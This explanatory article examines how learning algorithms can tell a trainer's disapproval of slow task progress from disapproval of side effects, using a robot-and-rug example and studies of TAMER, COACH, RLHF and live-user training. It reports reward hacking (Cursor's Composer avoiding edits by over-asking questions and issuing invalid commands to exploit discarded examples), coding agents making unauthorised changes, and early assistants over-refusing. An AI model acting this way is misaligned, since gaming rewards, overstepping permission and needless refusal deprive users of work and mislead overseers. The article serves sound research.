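# Telling disapproval of poor task progress from disapproval of side effects

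## What disapproval of an agent's action can mean

People train many learning agents partly by watching them act and signaling approval or disapproval, often with just a click. This technique suits tasks that a person can judge but couldn't easily perform or write down as a formula. However, a person who disapproves of an action may think that it served the task badly, that it damaged something unrelated to the task, or both, and the click is the same in every case. Researchers disagree about how a learning algorithm should use such a click.

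### The task and the person watching

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, the agent (a robot, say, or a program) takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The task reward R(s, a) is a number that scores action a in state s for progress on the assigned task. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of task rewards over a run, and since chance plays a part, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

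E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. At γ = 1, they count equally.

An approval channel is a button, click or similar signal that a person uses to approve or disapprove of what an agent did. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, call this evaluative feedback. It is appealing because a trainer who could never do the task herself can usually still tell good behaviour from bad. But Zhang and colleagues name "correctly interpreting the feedback signal" as one of the main challenges. Some algorithms treat a click as a rating of the present action alone, while others treat it as a forecast of how well things will go from there on. These interpretations differ in how far ahead they assume the trainer is looking,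 but neither specifies which of the action's effects she is considering.

### What counts as a side effect

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines negative side effects as "undesired, unmodeled effects" of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. This excludes effects nobody minds and bad effects that the task reward already counts. If a delivery robot's reward penalizes time, for example, dawdling is poor task performance rather than a side effect. The boundary therefore depends on what the designer wrote into the reward. If the designer had also penalized dirtying rugs, a dirty rug would count as poor task performance too. The trainer giving feedback has usually never seen the reward function, so she has no particular reason to separate her complaints according to what it covers.

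An agent can have a sensible objective and still cause side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, but soaks people on the pavement because it doesn't slow down for puddles. Driving this way is optimal for a car that minimises travel time. The paper also describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

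Language-model agents do similar things to files and email. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave frontier coding agents 150 small jobs. One job was to write a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without appending the same content again on a second run. An agent met that last requirement by emptying the second file, which the user had never asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the jobs, but only 37% without causing the specific harm being tested for. These rates don't show how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because the benchmark was drawn from requests that a model had reworded until a weaker agent did the job and caused damage along the way.

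*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also uses tasks that contain traps, but they are closer to routine office work. It tests 11 language models on 201 jobs involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also changed something the user had not authorised. Typically, the agent commented on an internal ticket when the user had asked it only to answer a customer's email. The share falls to 4.1% when the deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting, are excluded. These are breaches of permission, and some of them may have done no harm. Agents that do their tasks equally well can still differ widely in their side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

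### Three routes past a rug

Saisubramanian and colleagues illustrate side effects with a robot that must push a box across a room as fast as it can, and whose model of the room omits the box's effect on a rug. A small version of their example makes the ambiguity easy to quantify. Each step carries a penalty of 1, later steps count as much as earlier ones, and the robot can sense the rug but has no information about whether anyone cares about it. There are three routes. In the last column, d is the number of extra steps the trainer would accept to keep the rug clean.

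| Route | Steps | Rug | Task return | Value to the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | dirty | −10 | −10 − d |
| 2 | 14 | clean | −14 | −14 |
| 3 | 14 | dirty | −14 | −14 − d |

The robot takes route 3 and the trainer disapproves. Route 3 is as slow as route 2 and as dirty as route 1, so she could be objecting to the slowness, the rug, or both.

The last column shows how little we can learn from the click. Route 3 is worse than route 1 by 4, whatever d is, and worse than route 2 by d, so a trainer has reason to disapprove of it whether or not they care about the rug. But the choice between routes 1 and 2 depends only on whether d is more or less than 4, which we can't tell from the click. As Saisubramanian and colleagues remark, a user may well tolerate some dirt if avoiding the rug makes the job take ten times as long.

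Feedback on the other two routes would be more informative. No route is faster than route 1, so a trainer who knows this and still disapproves of it must be objecting to something other than speed. Nothing gets dirty on route 2, so disapproval of it suggests that the trainer finds it too slow. But the robot has to come across those routes first, and in a real house, with its doorways, lamps and chair legs, few pairs of routes differ in only one respect.

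Having the trainer judge single steps helps only a little, because the step on which the box first touches the rug may also be the step on which the robot leaves the short path. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that people may find it difficult to approve or disapprove of isolated actions, since a single action doesn't convey the agent's overall behaviour.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Suppose the trainer minded the rug, but the learning algorithm treats her complaint as one about the task. It learns that 14 steps is too slow. That counts against route 2 as much as route 3, so the robot switches to route 1 and drives the box over the rug again, even though she wanted route 2. If she disapproves a second time, there is no faster route to switch to, and an algorithm that treats every complaint as one about the task can only keep revising its estimate of what the task is. It might learn,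 for example, that the box belongs somewhere else. To prevent this kind of damage, Saisubramanian and colleagues give the side-effect penalty (a learned number for how bad an action's side effects are) its own reward function. They argue that with this separation, learning about side effects cannot leave the agent's model of its task "corrupted".

Experiments with a robot arm show that feedback about one part of a task can easily distort an algorithm's estimate of another. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues asked twelve people to correct the arm by pushing it while it carried a cup. In one task, the arm held the cup at the right angle but too high above the table. A person pushing the arm down can easily tilt the cup by accident, and an algorithm that treats every change as intended will then revise its correct estimate of how to hold the cup.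 When the algorithm updated only its estimate for whatever the push had changed most, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, but in that task it also ended with a worse estimate of the height. Height and tilt were both part of the arm's objective from the start, so the algorithm confused two parts of the task, and neither was a side effect in the strict sense. A click is probably no easier to interpret than a push, since it has no direction or force.

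In the reverse case, the trainer objects to the slowness and doesn't care about the rug, but the algorithm treats her disapproval as a complaint about a side effect. It attaches a penalty to the rug, so the robot switches to route 2, which is just as slow, when she wanted route 1. When she disapproves again, the algorithm has to penalize something on route 2, and every route has some harmless feature it can pick, such as a doorway or a strip of bare floor. Each complaint about speed puts another harmless thing off limits, so the remaining routes get longer and she has more reason to complain.

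The approval queries that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe depend on trainers disapproving of actions only because of their side effects. The method gives each approved action a side-effect penalty of zero and each disapproved action one fixed penalty. In their experiments, this penalty equalled the largest in the problem, so a trainer who disapproved of a harmless action out of impatience would have marked it as one of the most harmful the robot could take.

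Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) produced this sort of needless avoidance in an experiment reported in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. A robot arm was supposed to keep away from a laptop, which stood beside a cup that didn't matter. Any correction that moved the arm away from the laptop also changed its distance from the cup, and every model trained on such corrections heavily penalized the area around both objects. One model did learn that only the laptop mattered when the corrections consisted of moving the laptop while the arm repeated the same motion, since only the laptop could then explain the change. The confusion was between two objects, and the researchers generated the corrections themselves, but a robot that misreads a complaint about speed can be expected to avoid things nobody minds in the same way.

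So the same click on route 3 can send the robot down route 1 when the trainer wanted route 2, or the reverse. If she minded both the delay and the dirt, an algorithm that read her complaint correctly would still need to know how d compares with 4 to pick the route she wanted.

### Four positions and what divides them

Researchers have taken four approaches to the ambiguity. In single-channel learning, they treat each click as a judgement of the whole action and fit one approval score to all the clicks, which leaves the trainer to weigh the task against side effects. In inference methods, they estimate what each disapproval was about and update only that part of what the agent has learned. Others collect feedback about side effects through a separate channel and use it only to learn the side-effect penalty. Those who favour ranking or capping keep the penalty out of the task reward after learning,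 either by optimising one objective before the other (a lexicographic ordering, often with some slack, or permitted loss, on the first objective) or by capping expected side effects.

Saisubramanian and colleagues defend both collecting the feedback separately and keeping the objectives separate, but it is possible to do the first without the second. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) learns a penalty from approvals, corrections and other feedback about side effects, then combines it with the task reward using fixed weights. Someone has to choose those weights, and the choice determines which route the box-pushing robot takes. It takes route 2 if a dirty rug is penalized more than 4 steps, and route 1 if it is penalized less.

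Much of the disagreement is about whether a trainer can keep her judgement of the task apart from her judgement of side effects, even when a researcher asks her to. A separate channel for side effects is of little use if annoyance at a slow robot affects her answers about the rug. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a game in which 18 people taught a virtual cook to bake a cake, gives some reason to doubt that she can. Players had a reward slider for telling the cook how she was doing, but they also used it to encourage actions they hoped she would take next. They were mixing feedback on past actions with guidance about future ones, rather than task progress with side effects, but they did use one signal for a purpose its designers hadn't planned.

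The positions also differ on whether ranking or capping the objectives leads to better behaviour than adding them up. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue against a sum partly because time spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug come in different units. With a sum, however, the designer doesn't have to declare that one objective outranks the other.

Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the task above avoiding side effects, and consider only side effects that are unwelcome but not catastrophic. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, put avoiding side effects first. Their agent changes only the features of the world that it knows it may change, and it can ask the user about a few of the others. In their example, a carpet lies on the quickest path, and the agent stays off it until the user gives permission. In the case of the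 box and the rug, the agent takes route 1 if the task comes first with no slack, and route 2 if avoiding side effects comes first.

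## The case for one approval score

Before a robot can use fixed weights or a ranking, a designer has to decide how much a clean rug matters. With a single approval score, the trainer's judgment of a route already reflects her own trade-off between delay and dirt. She doesn't have to work out how many extra steps she would accept to keep the rug clean, and the robot doesn't need that number either, as long as it learns which route she likes best. If the robot learns the two objectives separately, the designer has to combine them, and may weight them in a way the trainer would have rejected.

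A single click is also easy for a trainer to give. Knox and Stone note in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that a trainer will sometimes know that an agent has done well or badly without being able to work out exactly why. She can still click, but she would have to guess if she had to say what she objected to. She also doesn't need a programmer when her preferences change. Knox, Stone and Breazeal showed in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013) that a trainer can teach the same robot quite different behaviours by changing little except her feedback, so the same software could serve households that differ in how much they care about their rugs.

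### Learning from overall verdicts

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), uses no task reward. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much the trainer will approve of action a in state s. At each time step, it compares any feedback on what it has just done with the approval it had predicted, and adjusts the function to reduce the difference. Then it takes the action with the highest predicted approval. If the trainer gives no feedback, the function stays the same, because she may have stopped watching.

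A TAMER agent chooses each action by its predicted approval alone, without summing over future steps. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered where the action is leading. The predictions don't have to match the trainer's scores exactly, as long as they rank the actions in the same order. In two test domains, people with no special expertise trained TAMER agents to a good policy faster than agents could learn one on their own.

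TAMER assumes that a trainer would give the same action the same score whenever she saw it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. This task closely resembles the box and the rug, except that the instructions named both concerns. Trainers rated every step on one slider, from −50 to 50. The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour so that in the last of three runs it always took a roundabout path that avoided the green squares. Trainers gave the first step of that path an average of +9.8 if the dog had walked through green squares in the first two runs, −10.8 if it had taken the shortest path that avoided them, and −18.3 if it had taken the roundabout path all along.

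MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats feedback as a judgement relative to the agent's current behaviour. Their model of the trainer's feedback is a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it carries on as usual, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, without first fitting a table of scores.

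Suppose the trainer would accept six extra steps for a clean rug, so that routes 1, 2 and 3 are worth −16, −14 and −20 to her. If the robot has been taking route 3, route 1 is an improvement of 4 and she should approve of it. If it has been taking route 2, route 1 is a loss of 2 and she should disapprove. TAMER would treat those clicks as conflicting ratings of one action. COACH can account for both, but it still treats each click as feedback on everything the action did.

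One of the researchers tried to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. The robot learned all five with COACH, but with TAMER it learned only the three that needed no staged training. Praise could even make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. After many rewards in quick succession had taught the robot to stay still in front of a ball, one more reward made it move off, because a single reward was less approval than TAMER had learned to predict.

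Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. As Zhang and colleagues recount, researchers extended them to deep neural networks that learn from raw video-game images, and some agents trained with the new version of TAMER came to outplay their trainers. Others stopped asking for ratings and asked people to choose between two short clips of behaviour. In a version that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, the clips lasted a second or two, and the algorithm looked for a reward function that would explain the choices:

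P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r(A) is the total reward in clip A. People had to judge as little as 1% of what the agent did. Developers of language models went on to use the same kind of comparison, with two written answers in place of two clips. It remains single-channel learning if the person simply picks whichever is better overall.

### What the clicks leave open

A verdict can contain the trainer's trade-off without revealing it. Suppose the robot has only ever taken route 3, and the trainer's disapproval counts as −1. Let "slow" be 1 for a route of 14 steps and 0 for a route of 10, and let "rug" be 1 if the rug gets dirty and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest model predicts approval from these two features:

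predicted approval = w₁ × slow + w₂ × rug

Route 3 has both features, so the click requires only that w₁ + w₂ = −1. The blame can fall entirely on slowness, entirely on the rug, or on both in any proportion. A common convention is to choose the weights whose squares have the lowest sum, which gives each feature −0.5. Gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction that Knox and Stone used with linear models like this one, reaches the same weights if it starts from zero, because every step changes both equally.

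| Route | Slow | Rug | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The robot has learned to avoid route 3, but it rates the dirty short route and the clean long one equally. More disapprovals of route 3 would only repeat the same equation, so the two weights are not identifiable from any amount of this data.

Even the tie depends on how the designer describes the routes. If "slow" counts extra steps, its value for route 3 is 4, and the equation becomes 4w₁ + w₂ = −1. The smallest weights are now −4/17 for each extra step and −1/17 for the rug. Predicted approval is about −0.94 for route 2 and −0.06 for route 1, so the robot drives over the rug. The trainer never expressed that preference; it comes entirely from the choice of units. With single-channel learning, the designer can avoid choosing weights only if there is enough varied data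 to determine them.

A defender can reply that the robot wouldn't stay on route 3. A TAMER agent abandons an action once its predicted approval falls below that of another, so the trainer's disapproval leads to more varied data. If the robot tries route 1 next and she disapproves of that too, then w₂ must be −1 and w₁ must be 0, and the robot switches to route 2. Learning this way dirties one more rug, which is tolerable, but the extra mistake would not be tolerable if it destroyed something irreplaceable.

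The reply works less well if she disapproves of route 2 too, perhaps because she had hoped for a robot both fast and clean. The best fit to all three clicks then gives each feature −2/3, and the tie returns. To break it, she would have to grade her disapproval or say which of routes 1 and 2 she prefers. That comparison would be enough in this room, without an explanation. But the robot would learn only whether she would accept more or fewer than 4 extra steps, so it might have to guess again in a room where the clean route took 10 extra steps.

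### One score for help and harm

Language models provide a much larger test of whether one score can cover two concerns. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected two sets of judgements. For one set, paid workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. Anthropic then trained a single preference model, a network that gives each answer one score, on both sets. The workers judged helpfulness and harm separately, so the two concerns shared only the score. Harmful answers also aren't strictly side effects, because the harmful content is often exactly what the user asked for.

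The judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained on only one set did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Models trained on a mixture learned both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Raising the weight on harmlessness errors from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but by only 1.5% in a model with 52 billion.

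This is good evidence for a single score, since it suggests that part of the conflict came from the limits of small models. Bai and colleagues think that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones and scoring the answers accordingly. That works when the request shows which concern applies. But both concerns apply to the same route past the rug, so recognising the situation wouldn't determine how much weight the robot should give each.

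The assistants that Anthropic trained with these scores were sometimes less balanced than the preference models. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to any sensitive subject, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing a harmful request is an easy way to score well, while being helpful takes more skill, so training overshot on harmlessness and fell short on helpfulness. The data also contributed, because workers had always picked the more harmful answer, which gave the model little chance to learn what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by including more requests for help in the training, so the proportion of requests was in effect a weight that the designers chose.

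Anthropic at first used human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept it for helpfulness but used feedback from an AI model for harmlessness. A later method, Safe RLHF, trains a separate model to score each.

### Training Composer on its users

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding agent on how users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method, which Cursor used first on a model called Tab and then on its agent, Composer. The company releases a version of Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests it before releasing the next version. The cycle takes about five hours. Training on real users is attractive because they are much harder to simulate than their computers.

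Cursor tested the results in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on live users. Edits that persisted in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both measures probably mix task progress with side effects. A programmer may undo an edit or complain about it because it doesn't work, or because it also changed something she wanted left alone. Users evidently liked the new version better overall, which is what single-channel learning is meant to achieve. But we can't tell from these figures whether Composer made fewer unwanted changes or wrote better code.

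Training on users also caused a problem. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model learned to answer risky requests with clarifying questions, which contain no code for users to reject. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. Editing rates fell steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward.

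The mixed signal may help explain why Composer avoided editing instead of learning to edit better. A user may have rejected an edit because it was wrong or because it was too sweeping, and a penalty that doesn't distinguish between the two gives little guidance on what to change. Composer could avoid both complaints by asking a question instead of editing. Similarly, a robot that never moved the box would avoid disapproval for both taking a slow route and dirtying a rug.

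The continuing fall in editing needs a different explanation. Jackson and colleagues blame a "quirk in our reward function", which they don't describe further. A reward of −1 for a rejected edit and 0 for everything else, for example, would have this effect, because a question could never score worse than an edit. Collecting feedback about side effects separately wouldn't have helped, because an agent that never edits causes no side effects for users to report. Composer needed an incentive to edit, and Cursor reports providing one by changing the reward, not by asking users what they had objected to.

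Composer also learned to issue invalid commands on jobs it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples that contained them. Cursor fixed this loophole, which was unrelated to mixed signals, by counting those examples as failures.

### Whether more data and monitoring are enough

Defenders of a single score say developers can correct such errors. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempt to exploit the reward reveals a flaw that developers can fix. More varied data can separate features that used to occur together, and monitoring can catch the errors that remain.

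Results from Meta give this reply mixed support. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on heart reactions, which users leave on about 0.1% of its messages. In a live test, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts than a version trained without them. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

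The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, and filtering its training data barely helped. Han and colleagues relied instead on separate scores for safety and helpfulness, so even with one-tap feedback they had to choose how much weight to give the hearts. At the lower of the weights they tried, hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%, while at the higher weight the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

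*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot at Meta, reports that models trained to predict a thumbs-up had the opposite bias to Composer's. They favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users tend to ignore the button after an early question and press it after the final answer. They also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. The developers judged thumbs-up predictions unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

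The same project shows how useful monitoring can be. The developers tracked refusals, preachy tone, emoji and other habits, and faults that appeared in one version usually faded within the next few. In version 12, the scoring model rated the new chatbot's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, yet a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The developers took this as a sign that they had optimised too hard. They kept the first figure below 65% from then on, and usage began to rise again.

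However, the developers were correcting faults they had thought to measure. Cursor, too, noticed the fall in editing only because it was counting edits as well as rewarding Composer. A designer who leaves a side effect out of the task reward may also fail to monitor it. Composer also usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so if a programmer discovers a week later that the edit deleted something she needed, the training may already have counted it as a success. A separate question about side effects wouldn't let her report damage she hadn't seen either, though it might prompt her to look for it.

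By May 2026, Cursor was adding more specific feedback to the overall reward. One bad command among hundreds hardly changes the reward for a long job, and that reward barely shows where the mistake occurred. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint where the model went wrong, such as a list of the tools it could use, and then training the model to act without the hint as it had with it. The hint gives the model information that a click doesn't provide, but Cursor has to identify the mistake before writing the hint.

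## The case for inferring what each disapproval was about

A single click doesn't show why a trainer disapproved, but a series of clicks may contain enough evidence to infer the reason. If she disapproves of two routes that dirty the rug and approves of a slow one that keeps it clean, she probably objects to the dirty rug. Inference methods therefore keep the single button instead of asking her for reasons, and estimate what each disapproval was about from the pattern of her feedback.

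An inference method keeps several explanations open until the evidence favours one, whereas the single approval score split the blame for route 3 by convention. While the robot is unsure, it can also look for the most informative route.

### Weighing three explanations

Suppose the robot considers three explanations of the trainer's clicks: she objects to slowness, she objects to the rug getting dirty, or she objects to either. It starts by giving each a probability of one third. It also assumes that she clicks the wrong way 10% of the time, at random. After each click, Bayes' rule tells it to multiply the probability of each explanation by the chance of that click if the explanation were true:

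P(explanation | click) ∝ P(click | explanation) × P(explanation)

The robot then rescales the three results so that they add up to 1.

| Feedback so far | Slowness | Rug | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Disapproves of route 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Also disapproves of route 1 | 0.053 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Also approves of route 2 | 0.011 | 0.890 | 0.099 |

Route 3 is slow and dirty, so all three explanations give its disapproval a 90% chance and their probabilities don't change. Route 1 is fast, so a trainer who objected only to slowness would have disapproved of it only by mistake. Route 2 is slow but clean, so approving it would be a mistake under both "slowness" and "either". Multiplying the chances of the last two clicks gives 0.01 for slowness, 0.81 for dirt and 0.09 for "either", and dividing each by their sum gives the bottom row. The robot should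 take route 2.

If she had disapproved of route 2 as well, "either" would have risen to 0.818. The single approval score ended in a tie on the same three clicks, but here the robot would know that she probably minds both things and that it still has to learn how many extra steps a clean rug is worth to her.

A click is informative only if the explanations predict different responses. More disapprovals of route 3 would not help distinguish them, but two well-chosen queries are nearly enough to identify the right one. Whether the robot can learn the target at all therefore depends on the choice of queries, and a robot that always takes the route it currently thinks best may never try the ones that would tell the explanations apart.

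Researchers have used richer models of the trainer than a fixed error rate. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) models the probabilities of approval and disapproval as depending on the advantage of the latest action, with the remaining probability assigned to no feedback. Silence is therefore also evidence, whereas TAMER ignores it. Losey and colleagues simplified the inference for their robot arm by assuming that a person means to change only one feature with each push, though she may change a different one a moment later. The equivalent assumption for clicks would be that each disapproval is about only one thing.

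Inferring what a disapproval was about also requires thinking of possible explanations, which Gallego (2026) left to language models in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a small grid with a box in the way. Pushing the box straight down scored 45 on the visible reward but left it permanently stuck in a corner, which lowered the true score to 35. A short detour scored 43 on both. After each step, the agent received a one-bit warning if the step had been dangerous, and between rounds it rewrote its own instructions to reflect what it thought the warnings were about. Within three rounds of three attempts each, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually took the detour. One agent had written that certain cells were dangerous to enter from the north.

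A single warning per attempt that didn't identify the step eventually worked just as well, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn from one click per route. But Gallego's warnings were always about danger, so the agent had to infer only which hazard they referred to, not whether they were about its speed.

### When more clicks cannot settle it

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would reveal it. The reason for the trainer's disapproval is not identifiable in a house where every long route crosses a rug and every short one avoids it. "Slowness", "rug" and "either" predict the same click for every route there, and so does any division of blame, such as nine parts slowness to one part rug. Even ten thousand clicks would leave the robot's probabilities unchanged. If the designer had initially given "rug" a probability of 0.8, it would still be 0.8, but it would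 look like something the robot had learned from the trainer.

In that house, the robot can choose the best route without working out how much of the disapproval was about slow progress and how much was about side effects, because the short route is also the clean one. If somebody moves a rug onto the short path, this is no longer true, and the robot may choose the wrong route.

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers infer a person's reward function from how she acts. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh point out that watching someone do one task cannot identify her reward function, because infinitely many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal. They address this by changing the task while the person's underlying concerns stay fixed.

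They write the reward that a person acts on in each task as

Y = θ* + R

The agent knows R, the reward for the current task, but has to learn θ*, which covers everything the person cares about regardless of the task. In the paper's example, R rewards a car for parallel parking, while θ* includes courtesy to other drivers, since a car can park neatly and still block in its neighbours. For the box-pushing robot, θ* would be the side-effect penalty with its sign reversed.

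Knowing R helps a great deal because it fixes the penalty for each extra step at 1, so the robot only has to find d, the number of extra steps the trainer would accept to keep the rug clean. Say d lies between 0 and 16. The robot first watches her in a room where the clean route takes 8 extra steps. If she takes it, d is at least 8, and the robot next picks a room where the clean route takes 12; if she doesn't, it picks one where the clean route takes 4. Each room halves the range, so four rooms determine d to within one step. Amin and colleagues' algorithm runs a search like this on every state of the world at once, and the number of tasks it needs grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

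That result depends on the agent being free to invent tasks. When tasks arrive in any order, Amin and colleagues instead limit how often the agent can surprise the person by doing noticeably worse than she would have done. The agent keeps a region of possible values for θ* and acts on the one at its centre. After each surprise the person demonstrates what she would have done, and the agent cuts away the part of the region that conflicts with her choice. For n unknown quantities and a tolerance of ε, their proof allows at most

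2n(n + 1) ln(4√n / ε)

surprises. With a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to about 48 for two unknown quantities and about 1,065 for ten. These are worst cases, and most households would be kinder than an adversary choosing the tasks. Still, they also prove that no algorithm can avoid a worst case that grows at least in proportion to n, and a house contains far more than ten things a robot might damage.

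The agent may never learn θ*, despite the limit on surprises. If the tasks are all alike, it can behave well for years while knowing very little about θ*. If a lamp always stands beside the rug, so that every route affects both or neither, the agent can't learn which of them the trainer cares about under any task reward.

### Learning from several tasks

Amin and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) tests the idea in simulation, with an agent that didn't choose its tasks or ask questions. The method starts from the task reward and demonstrations by an expert who behaves safely. It looks for the best policy under the current estimate of what is forbidden, then forbids whatever that policy does that the expert doesn't. Repeating this should rule out high-reward behaviour that the expert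 could have chosen but avoided.

With only one task, the method tends to forbid too much. The learner explores every part of the world with some probability, while the expert visits only the places her task requires. Forbidding everywhere else perfectly separates the learner's behavior from the expert's, so the algorithm bans whatever the expert didn't do, even if it was safe. A robot that watched someone carry a box along one wall might conclude that the rug, the doorway and the bare floor were all off limits. If it also watched her fetch a chair from across the room, it would see her cross the bare floor but still walk around the rug.

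Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. From demonstrations of one task, the algorithm inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning from each task separately and combining the ten results failed too. When the algorithm had to find one set of walls to explain all ten tasks together, it roughly recovered the maze. Identifying a constraint exactly would have required as many sufficiently different experts as there are combinations of state and action, so they argue for aiming instead to be safe on average in new tasks that resemble the demonstrated ones. For that, the agent doesn't need to know the penalty for places it will never have a reason to visit.

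Holding the penalty fixed across tasks is a strong assumption. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that a single shared penalty may not exist if the demonstrator is respecting a cap. Suppose she allows herself to cross the rug on half of her trips. A penalty can explain this mixed behaviour only if it exactly equals the number of steps that crossing saves, so it would have to be 4 in a task where crossing saves 4 steps and 10 in a task where it saves 10. Kim and colleagues get around this by rescaling what they have learned to fit each task.

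What the agent learns may also fail to transfer to a different machine. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that methods like Kim's recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. For example, a driver avoiding a tree also stays out of the area just in front of it, where she could no longer brake in time. If an agent learned to avoid that area, it would avoid more space than necessary in a car with better brakes and too little to be safe in a car with worse brakes.

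Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, looked at how different the tasks have to be. They split the reward into a known part for the task and an unknown "common-sense" part that applies to everything a robot does. In one experiment, the common-sense part rewarded a simulated robot arm for moving its hand at a certain speed. From 60,000 demonstrations of a single task, the algorithm produced an agent that moved at about the right speed. But the reward it had learned had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one, and a new agent trained on the learned reward didn't pick up the right speed, even on the same task.

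Varying the target within one task helped only with that task. New agents reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed when the target moved, but only 20% to 50% when the task changed, for example from closing a drawer to pressing a button. Training on six different tasks worked much better. On a task not used to learn the reward, the correlation was 0.88, and the arm moved at 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent trained on the task reward alone. A version that learned each task's whole reward, without separating out the known part, reached only 0.11 and failed about a third of the time. This suggests that the box-pushing robot would learn more about rugs from a variety of chores than from moving the box to different places in one room.

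### From demonstrations to clicks

All of these methods learn from demonstrations, which contain more information than approval. A person who demonstrates a route shows that she prefers it to every other route. If she disapproves of a route, she shows only that she wanted a different one. That identifies the route she prefers if there are only two, but if there are a hundred, it could be any of the other ninety-nine.

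Before each demonstration in Amin and colleagues' procedure, the person only has to indicate whether the agent did noticeably worse than she would have done, and she could do that with a click. Varied tasks would also help a trainer with only a button, because they separate features that usually occur together. Ngui and colleagues separated features within a single task by moving an object while the robot arm repeated its motion. Similarly, a trainer with a button could roll up the rug and have the robot repeat the 14 steps of route 3. If she now approved, her earlier disapproval was probably about the rug.

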